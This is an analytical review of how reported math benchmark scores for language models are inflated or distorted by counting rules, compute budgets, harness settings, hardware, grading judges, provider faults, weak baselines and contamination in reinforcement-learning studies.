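On single attempts, the order is o3-mini, Grok 3 mini, Grok 3. Replacing only the Grok scores with votes reverses it completely.

An xAI engineer replied that OpenAI had published misleading comparisons too. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI (2025) had used the same kind of chart in its launch post for o3-mini, with shaded regions on the AIME 2024 bars showing majority votes of 64. But that chart compared only OpenAI's own models, and the shading distinguished majority-vote scores from single-attempt scores.

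xAI did state its counting rule, and there is no reason to doubt the 93.3%. What the numbers don't support is the claim that Grok 3 beat o3-mini, since nobody had given o3-mini 64 votes on the same contest. They don't firmly establish the opposite either. The 9-point gap on single attempts is about three problems out of 30, and two different organizations measured the two scores.

### o3 on FrontierMath

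OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and said it had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that manages a model's tools and attempts), more computing per problem, or a different set of problems. The benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290 in the meantime. The change in problems can't explain the whole gap if the larger set includes the original 180. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems has solved 45, so it would still score 15.5% on the 290 if it failed every new problem.

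The model had also changed. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had optimized the released o3 for speed and cost. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own reasoning benchmark, confirmed that the public o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, adds that OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matches Epoch AI's. The 25% therefore most likely came from a version of o3 with far more computing than customers could buy. The published results don't show how much of the gap came from computing and how much from changes to the model.

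o3-mini shows a similar gap. OpenAI's launch post says it solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt at high effort with a Python tool, and calls the number provisional. Epoch AI got 11%.

Mixing Epoch AI's scores with OpenAI's gives the wrong ranking of o3 and o4-mini. In Epoch AI's April tests, o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%, ahead of the released o3. A reader who compared that o4-mini score with OpenAI's December figure for o3 would have put o3 first.

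### GPT-5 at the International Mathematical Olympiad

In MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues used best-of-32 selection rather than single attempts for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), whose six problems require full proofs.

Two correct proofs are rarely worded the same way, so a majority vote doesn't work. Instead, the model wrote 32 proofs for each problem and judged them in a knockout tournament. Human experts graded only the winner, on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7 points. The team repeated the whole procedure four times and averaged the results.

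GPT-5 came first with 16 of 42 points, or 38%, three points short of a bronze medal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 13.3, and Grok 4 got 5. GPT-5's 24 graded answers cost about $200, since each required generating 32 proofs and running a tournament to choose among them.

One judge also looked at some of the unselected proofs. Many were very weak, and the judge estimated that the models would probably have scored below 10% without selection. If that is right, selection roughly quadrupled GPT-5's score. But the estimate covers all the models together and rests on a quick reading of a subset, without formal grading. The same experts could replace it with a real pass@1 by grading a few randomly chosen proofs per problem.

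Selecting among a model's answers to a problem can't raise its score if none of them earns any points. GPT-5 scored zero on problems 2 and 6 in all four runs and got about three quarters of its points from problems 4 and 5.

### Using high-compute scores

High-compute scores are still worth publishing alongside pass@1. They show what a system can reach when someone is willing to pay for the compute, which matters to a mathematician with one important problem and to anyone assessing the risks of a new model. They can also be an early sign of what models will soon do with much less compute. OpenAI needed 1,000 ranked answers per problem for o1 to reach 93% on AIME 2024. Less than a year later, gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, scored 92.1% on the same contest with single attempts and no tools. Exposure to the 2024 problems probably doesn't explain this, since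 the model also scored 91.7% on AIME 2025, which took place after its June 2024 knowledge cutoff.

Two high-compute scores are comparable only if both models had the same counting rule, the same tools and a similar budget. Budgets can differ even when the number of attempts is the same. In MathArena's final-answer contests, Grok 4 Fast scored within a point of GPT-5 but cost $0.18 per contest, against $4.83 for GPT-5. A buyer could reasonably compare one GPT-5 attempt with a vote among 26 Grok 4 Fast attempts, which together cost about the same. A researcher who wants to know which model reasons better per attempt would compare one attempt from each. When the models' effort labels don't match, developers can test every effort level and plot accuracy against cost, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss with answer length in place of cost.

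Both systems must also get the same help from the answer key. Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and moving up only after a check shows that the answer is wrong. This matched or beat a fixed top effort for every model and benchmark, but that was almost guaranteed, because the system stops when a check finds a correct answer and still gets a top-effort attempt if the lower-effort ones fail. It also reduced cost for most of the proprietary models, which is a real benefit for users who have such a checker. To show a gain in accuracy, Sun and colleagues would have to give the top-effort model the same number of checked attempts.

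## How much does the test set-up change a score?

Developers usually disclose the effort level and tools behind a score, but they often leave out many smaller settings. An evaluator chooses these in a harness, the software that prompts the model, sets its limits and tools, extracts its answer and grades it. A problem from the Harvard–MIT tournament can illustrate these steps. It asks for the height of a conical flask in which the water is 1 inch deep when the flask stands on its base and 2 inches deep when it points downward. The correct answer is 1/2 + √93/6, or about 2.11 inches.

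### Wording the prompt

The harness first adds an instruction, typically to put the final answer in a box, using a formatting command that a program can search for. It then inserts the text into the model's chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without their template, although some base models do better without one.

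Small changes in wording usually have small effects. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and averaged 64 attempts per problem. Moving the instruction from after the problem to before it changed AIME scores by less than 2 points, while repeating the same test changed them by up to 1.4. Switching between public copies of AIME had a larger effect, up to 3.9 points. Some AIME problems come with a diagram, and the copies differ in whether they include the code that draws it. The models mostly scored higher with the full diagram code.

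Occasionally, a harmless-looking phrase in the prompt can lower a model's score. When Dekoninck and colleagues first ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash on MathArena, it scored well below Google's own figure and failed some easy problems while solving harder ones. The phrase "think step by step" in their prompt had led the model to stop reasoning too early, and its score rose significantly once they removed it.

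### Sampling settings

The model then writes its solution one token at a time, and the temperature setting controls how random each choice is. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of picking it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A second setting, top_p, excludes unlikely tokens. With top_p at 0.9, the model chooses only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

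Developers of small models have tested them at very different temperatures. DeepSeek used 0.6 for its distilled models, while the developers of Oat-Zero used 0. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that a single model's score varied by up to 15 points. Varying top_p over the same range changed scores by up to 8 points. Accuracy generally rose with both settings.

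These maximums include some chance variation, even though Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs per setting on the small benchmarks. For DeepSeek's small model, the average of ten runs still has an error of 1.5 points. With that error, chance alone would put about 5 points between the best and worst of eleven equally good settings, and more for the most extreme of nine models. The temperature effect is too large for chance to explain, but chance could account for much of the 8-point difference from changing top_p.

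Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best settings for each model, since a shared temperature may suit one model better than another. But choosing the settings with the highest score on the test itself inflates that score through luck, as picking the best of many checkpoints does. Here, it would add about 2.4 points if all eleven settings were equally good. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the settings on other problems, or by using the developer's recommended values, as Zhu and colleagues did.

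### Token and tool limits

A harness also limits how many tokens the model may write. If the model reaches the limit halfway through the flask problem, there is no final answer to grade, and the harness marks the attempt wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues lowered the limit for three small reasoning models and found that their accuracy fell, especially on problems that need long solutions. Answers close to the usual limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. A higher limit would probably make only some of them correct, because long answers were wrong more often even when the model finished them.

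Token limits can affect frontier models too. Dekoninck and colleagues reproduced the nearly perfect AIME 2026 score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the model did poorly on Apex Shortlist, their set of harder contest problems, where it kept reaching the maximum of 128,000 tokens. They fixed this by turning on an outdated parameter, despite a warning in Anthropic's software against using it.

Limits on tool use can have even larger effects. MathArena originally allowed 20 tool calls on each Project Euler problem, which was plenty for the models of September 2025. Later open models often came close to the limit, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50% when MathArena raised it to 200. Closed models gained less because they had rationed their calls better. Although the original limit was the same for every model, the scores partly reflected how well each one could work within 20 calls.

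### Hardware and software

The computer that runs a model can change the model's answer through rounding. Most evaluators run open models in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. For example, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then rounds to 1.0078. But adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds back to 1, and so does adding 0.0027 afterward. The order depends on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on how many problems the computer handles at once.

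These errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model favored "know" over "have" by 6 percentage points on one hardware set-up, but favored "have" by 0.01 on another. The two solutions can then diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 with greedy decoding, which is supposed to remove all randomness. Across twelve hardware set-ups, its score had a standard deviation of 9 points. Using 32-bit numbers eliminated the variation, but doubled memory use and running time.

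A model's output can also depend on the number format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that a small model reproduced its output exactly within each of two 16-bit formats, but often gave different output when the format changed.

Hardware matters much less when evaluators average many sampled attempts. In BF16, the standard deviation across six set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.4 with 64. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs of the same model. With that much variation, resampling on identical hardware should give standard deviations of about 1.6 points with 16 attempts and 0.8 with 64. Changing the hardware therefore seems to have about the same effect as changing the evaluation seed, with no sign that it consistently raises or lowers scores.

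Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found that AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. If they averaged ten runs on each cluster, as they did in most of their AIME tests, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4.6 points between the best and worst clusters for the larger model. Hardware may have contributed to the differences, but probably by far less than the full 8 and 6 points.

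They also compared two complete harnesses, lighteval and evalchemy, on the same hardware. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 with both. S1.1-7B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. The 4.5-point gap is well above the one to two points they describe as typical. But with only three runs per harness, it is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

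### Extracting and grading the answer

After the model finishes, the harness has to find the answer in the model's output. The grader in *DeepSeek-R1* reads the contents of the box, rounds numbers where necessary and uses the algebra program SymPy to interpret expressions. This fails if the model doesn't use the box. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never used it on MathArena, however detailed the instructions were, so Dekoninck and colleagues began sending a follow-up message asking the model to restate its answer in the right format.

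The last step is to decide whether the answer matches the reference. On AIME this is easy because every answer is an integer. On the flask problem, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6, which equals the reference answer, but a grading model called Omni-Judge marked it wrong.

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) shows how grading can distort a ranking. Ballon and colleagues cleaned up the olympiad-level benchmark Omni-MATH and tested five models on the 4,181 exact-answer problems in the new version, Omni-MATH-2. They graded the same answers with GPT-5 mini and with Omni-Judge, a language model that Omni-MATH's creators trained to grade answers to the benchmark.

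| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Changing the judge from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini from third place to first. The two judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did but scored Kimi 4 points higher. The ranking changed because Omni-Judge's errors affected some models much more than others. A judge that was equally strict with every model would have preserved the ranking.

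Two mathematicians checked 100 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Leaving aside errors in the benchmark, they found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of cases, mostly because it failed to recognize equivalent answers. This is strong evidence against Omni-Judge, but the check covered only GPT-5, whose total score hardly depended on the judge. A similar check of Gemini's answers would have tested the change in ranking more directly.

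Even a good judge can't make up for a bad reference answer. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers $m$ and $n$ such that $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The reference lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2. GPT-5 gave the complete solution, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it didn't match the reference. Eleven of the 100 disagreements involved wrong or incomplete reference answers. Such errors are especially common among problems that no model solves. After closer checking, Dekoninck and colleagues had to discard half of the 24 candidates for Apex, their hardest contest set.

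Newer judges are much more reliable at comparing final answers. MathArena replaced its SymPy-based grader with a language model in August 2026 because the old one had become unreliable on harder problems. On earlier editions of ArXivMath, the new judge graded 99.65% of answers correctly. Judges can still disagree when grading is more subjective. MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark asks models to prove false statements and gives points for recognizing that they are false. Switching between four strong judges changed the scores of ten of the eleven models by at most 2.3 points, but raised Muse Spark Open's score by up to 7.5 points because many of its answers were ambiguous.

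### Faults at the provider

Most evaluators can't run the largest models themselves, so they send each problem over the internet to a provider. Epoch AI found that providers were the largest source of evaluation errors, particularly for recently released open models. Its tests used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or unfinished answers, or enforced lower token limits than they advertised. One ignored the requested effort level for gpt-oss-120b, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high effort. Most of these faults would affect a math test in the same way.

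In its experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. It doesn't do this for its published scores, so the experiment overstates how much failed requests would lower a careful evaluator's scores. When a provider ignores the effort setting, the error is harder to notice because the answers look normal. Early providers of the gpt-oss models always used medium effort, which Dekoninck and colleagues noticed only because they couldn't reproduce OpenAI's scores. By OpenAI's figures, that mistake would lower gpt-oss-120b's score on AIME 2025 by 12.5 points.

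By comparison, changing the prompt and temperature had little effect in Epoch AI's tests. gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond with different combinations, and repeating the test with unchanged settings produced a similar spread.

### Do independent reruns agree?

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond results for eight leading models with published scores, seven from the developers and one from an outside evaluator, and found no significant difference for any model. GPT-5, for example, scored 85.7% in OpenAI's test and 84.5% in Epoch AI's. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. These results suggest that the set-up does not routinely distort scores, because if it did, independent evaluators would often disagree with developers.

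This is good evidence against large, widespread exaggeration, but the comparison could easily miss small differences. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap had to exceed about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Those errors are about the size expected for a new set of questions, although both sides used the same 198. The agreement may not extend to tests where the computing budget matters more, such as FrontierMath, where OpenAI and Epoch AI got different results for o3.

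Researchers who retested small models reproduced some reported scores but not others. Zhu and colleagues came within 2.3 points of DeepSeek's AIME 2024 scores for all four distilled models. Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce the gains of 10 to 15 points that the developers of OpenRS had reported over DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured gains of less than 3 points, which chance could explain.

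The choice of coding harness, the software that lets a model write and run programs, seems to matter little on current research problems. Dekoninck and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on ArXivMath with three harnesses, and it scored between 40.4% and 42.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 45.3% and 48.1% with four harnesses. The differences amount to three or four answers. The comparison covers only two models and doesn't vary the grading, so problems with judges or providers remain possible.

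For small open models, the settings to match or tune are the chat template, temperature and token limit. Hardware matters mainly when the evaluator relies on a single run. For frontier models, evaluators often can't choose the temperature. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, uses each provider's default because some providers don't offer equivalent low-temperature settings. The larger risks with these models are an ignored effort level, a low token or tool limit, and a weak judge on hard problems. MathArena tries to catch such faults by reproducing a developer's score before publishing its own. This check needs a hard benchmark, since the faulty Opus 4.6 configuration passed on AIME.

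## Is a gain due to the training method or to the starting model?

Even a perfectly matched test can't show which of two training methods is better if they were applied to different starting models. A model's score after reinforcement learning reflects both what the starting model could already do and how much the training added, which also depends on the starting model. Both effects appear in the scores that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for SimpleRL-Zoo, a set of models that one research group trained with reinforcement learning from several base models.

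| Starting model | MATH-500, before and after | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3% → 12.0% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% → 77.9% | 3.3% → 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% → 76.9% | 20.7% → 22.7% |

This kind of training raises the AIME 2024 score of one 7-billion-parameter model by 11 points and that of another by 2. Before any reinforcement learning, the math model, which had extra mathematical pretraining, scores 17 points higher on AIME 2024 than the general model, despite a much lower token limit. The two base models are level on MATH-500.

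Mid-training can also change what reinforcement learning achieves. In the OctoThinker project, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama models extra training on high-quality mathematical text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this substantially improved the models both before and after reinforcement learning. A developer who adds mid-training, applies a new reinforcement learning method and reports only the final score credits the method with gains that may have come from the mid-training.

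### Further training of DeepSeek's small model

Comparing models that share a starting point can isolate the effect of the training method. Several groups have applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine of the resulting models with the same software. The standard errors for the gains below are calculated from the spread over their ten runs, so they include the randomness in sampling answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

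| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | AIME 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (start) | 28.7% | | 22.3% | |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 30.3% | 8.0 ± 2.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 7.6 ± 2.0 | 27.0% | 4.7 ± 2.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 24.0% | 1.7 ± 2.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 3.3 ± 2.4 | 24.0% | 1.7 ± 2.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 2.6 ± 2.9 | 22.7% | 0.4 ± 2.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 1.0 ± 2.1 | 24.7% | 2.4 ± 2.6 |
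| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 0.2 ± 2.4 | 21.3% | −1.0 ± 2.1 |
| L1-Max | 27.7% | −1.0 ± 2.0 | 21.0% | −1.3 ± 2.3 |
| L1-Exact | 24.4% | −4.3 ± 1.8 | 22.3% | 0.0 ± 2.1 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. They say that FastCuRL's and II-Thought's gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, and they interpret this as overfitting to the older test. The two L1 models are a special case because their developers were trying to shorten the answers.

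The paper is right that most of these models gained little or nothing, but DeepScaleR differs less from the rest than the paper suggests. The paper notes that the improvements fall within the range of scores that the starting model produces from run to run, which is too strict a test for an average of ten runs. By the standard errors above, FastCuRL and STILL-3 also improved on AIME 2024, and FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2025 is 2.3 standard errors. FastCuRL also matches DeepScaleR on MATH-500, at 87.9% against 87.8%. The evidence of overfitting is weak for any single model. STILL-3's gain shrinks the most from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025, by 4.3 points, but that drop has a standard error of about 3.5.

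Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested some of the same models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using 32 attempts per problem and the same limits for every model. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR scored 38.5%, compared with the 43.1% its developers had reported. STILL-3 scored 31.5%, compared with a reported 39.3%, and Open-RS3 scored 30.9%, compared with a reported 46.7%. All three retest scores are within about 3 points of those from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

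Tu and colleagues retested seven models on AIME 2024. Six scored lower than their published results, and the average drop across all seven was 5 points. On other benchmarks, only two of seven published scores were higher than the retest, so the inflation seems to be concentrated on the test that developers quoted most. Tu and colleagues warn that the published scores came from different metrics and sampling settings, so the gaps don't measure exaggeration alone. They also retested only the trained models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of each gain survived.

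Tu and colleagues also object to papers that give the trained model more attempts than the base model. Giving both models the same number of attempts can show what kind of gain the training produced. When Hochlehnert and colleagues did this on AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt but by only 0.2 with ten. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

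### Older and newer contests

The evidence of overfitting is stronger for models trained directly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points over the base model on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025. LIMR, also trained with reinforcement learning, gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so these differences between the two years are too large to be sampling noise.

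Much of Oat-Zero's 19-point fall between the two contests came from its starting model, which itself fell from 20.7% to 8.7%. Either a harder contest or exposure to the 2024 problems during pretraining would cause such a fall. Reinforcement learning raised the starting model's score on the 2024 contest but not on the newer one.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this pattern. Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME 2024 and from 0.0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025. Its developers used a different training method and starting model, and it had the higher token limit in these tests. Any of these differences could explain its better result on AIME 2025.

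### Supervised fine-tuning and the teacher's contribution

Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that SFT generalizes better than reinforcement learning. For example, OpenThinker-7B was trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 18 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025. s1.1-7B, also trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, beat the same Qwen model by 7 and 14 points.

These gains are real, but they include the teacher's help, as in DeepSeek's own comparison of the two methods. Most of the models trained from base Qwen had no such help. The models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B did benefit from R1, but their baseline already includes that benefit, so their measured gains include only what reinforcement learning added afterward.

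By imitating a teacher, the student may also have learned to solve problems that it could not easily have solved alone. On AIME 2024, s1.1 led its starting model by 5.7 points with one attempt and by 13.5 points with ten, the reverse of DeepScaleR's pattern. However, this comparison covers only 30 problems and one model of each kind.

A second comparison in the re-evaluation has a similar flaw. Hochlehnert and colleagues find that instruction tuning beats most reinforcement learning from base models. One of their examples is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scores 82.9% on MATH-500, while Oat-Zero scores 79.4%. But the Qwen team also trained that model with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

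SFT can overfit too. OpenThinker2 scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.5% for OpenThinker, but it scored lower than OpenThinker on MATH-500 (81.6% versus 88.3%) and OlympiadBench (46.9% versus 55.6%). Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that it did worse on benchmarks its developers had left out of their announcement, and they suspect that the choice of training data favored the benchmarks that were included.

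### Training on random rewards

An experiment from 2025 shows how much of a gain can come from the starting model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones:

- The majority reward treated the model's own most common answer to each training problem as correct.
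- The format reward went to every solution with something in the answer box.
- The incorrect reward went only to solutions that reached a particular wrong answer.
- The random reward went to each solution with a probability of 50%, regardless of its content.

Correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. On AIME 2024, the gains were 15.3 and 10.2 points. The model could not have learned any mathematics from the random rewards, because they carry no information about it.

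Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models, including Llama and OLMo 2. Incorrect and random rewards almost never helped the models outside the Qwen family, and often made them worse. The OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Two published methods, training on a model's own majority answers and training on a single problem, also worked on Qwen but often failed on other models. Researchers who tested a new reward only on Qwen therefore could not tell whether the reward had taught the model anything.

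### How good was the model before training?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) offer a simpler explanation for such gains in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They looked at seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting models than official releases or standardized tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored below a properly measured starting model.

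Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 64.3%, and two other groups got 63.6% and 64.8%. The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the gains:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Incorrect | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
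| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The chat template probably accounts for much of the difference. A base model has never learned to respond to a template, and Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that adding Qwen's official template sharply lowered the scores of both Qwen base models they tested. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to use the template, and the score recovers. In their tests, much of the apparent gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the accuracy it had without a template.

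In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. The team also says its main results hold across several prompts.

The last column of the table also has a weakness, because it subtracts one group's baseline from another group's final scores. A reader of the LessWrong version of the post objected that a better harness might add the same 15 points to the trained models. Chandak and colleagues agreed that the right test was to rerun every model under one set-up. They had not done this because, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not available. Their evidence gives reason to doubt the size of the published gains, but it can't establish the true size.

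### A bias in the algorithm

A low baseline doesn't explain how random rewards can change a model in any consistent direction. Shao and colleagues trace this to GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. GRPO has the model write a group of solutions to each problem, 16 in this case, and compares each solution's reward $r$ with the group's average:

$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

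where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the tokens of a solution more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. When rewards are random, $A$ averages zero for every solution, so the changes should cancel out.

They don't quite cancel, because GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move before the model writes new solutions. Let $R$ be the ratio of the token's current probability to its earlier one. Once $R$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, GRPO ignores any update that would raise it further, and once $R$ falls below $1-\epsilon$, it ignores any that would lower it further. Outside these limits, only updates that push the token back still count. With random rewards, the average update is therefore

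$$\mu\,\nabla R \times \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } R < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le R \le 1+\epsilon \\ -1 & \text{if } R > 1+\epsilon, \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive constant and $\nabla R$ is the direction that makes the token more likely.

Clipping favors tokens that were already likely. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 85% would have to reach 102% to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, while a token with a probability of 2% hits it at 2.4%. Over many updates, the tokens the model already tended to produce become even more likely.

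Shao and colleagues tested this by turning off the limits in three ways, and the steady improvement disappeared. Two of the three methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which might by itself explain the lack of improvement. Results from the third varied widely between training seeds, and some runs still reached high scores. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from a toy problem with two equally good actions. A standard algorithm behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted toward whichever action was more likely at the start. The toy problem has no test answers to memorize, so this bias does not depend on contamination.

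### Good habits from pretraining

Strengthening a model's habits raises its score only if those habits help it reach correct answers. Shao and colleagues identify one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often writes a Python program as part of its working and predicts the output because it can't run the program. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, and those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its solutions contained code.

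If both accuracies had stayed the same, that change in frequency would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half the actual gain. This estimate is crude because the model may have been choosing code for easier problems. To test the effect more directly, Shao and colleagues forced solutions to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python. Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6 and the general Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92% of its solutions but did better without code, and it used code less often after training with correct rewards.

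Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding only solutions without Python, which eliminated the gain from format rewards. But incorrect rewards still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so code can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the model also learned to repeat itself less.

These experiments show that a habit from pretraining can produce a large gain without any new mathematical knowledge. They don't rule out memorization, since a model could have learned the habit from solutions to the test problems themselves. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which counts against simple recall of answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story.

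### Contamination and newly generated arithmetic

Mingqi Wu and colleagues argue that contamination is the main cause. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can often complete a MATH-500 problem after seeing only part of it, while Llama rarely can. They say random rewards strengthen the memorized answers because those answers already have high probabilities.

To test this on problems that no model had seen, they wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 expressions with 5 steps and 700 with 10 steps, and tested it on 300 others of each length.

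Exact answers to these expressions often have many decimal places, so the model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. The correct reward therefore depends on how close the model's answer $a$ is to the true value $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This is a generous rule. One of their examples has the answer 8586.00036544592. A model that left out the only fraction in the sum would answer 8586 and still get a reward of 0.9998.

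With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random and incorrect rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on the 5-step problems, which faded on the 10-step ones. When the team reversed the correct reward, performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never beat its own untrained best of 16 attempts.

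This is good evidence that a strong math model does not benefit from random rewards on every mathematical task. It is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500, because arithmetic differs from contest problems in other ways. A long calculation leaves little choice of strategy, and writing a program that the model can't run doesn't help much when the hard part is predicting the output. A useful habit could therefore raise scores on unseen contest problems without improving arithmetic. The training problems and the form of the correct reward also differed from those in the MATH-500 experiment.

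Mingqi Wu and colleagues' explanation for the failure fits both accounts. They found that the model typically gives its tokens a probability of about 50% on 10-step expressions, so GRPO's bias has little to strengthen. That would be true of any unfamiliar task, whether or not the model had memorized MATH-500. They also measured the textual overlap between solutions from before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on 10-step arithmetic. Either memorization or confidence in a familiar method would produce high overlap.

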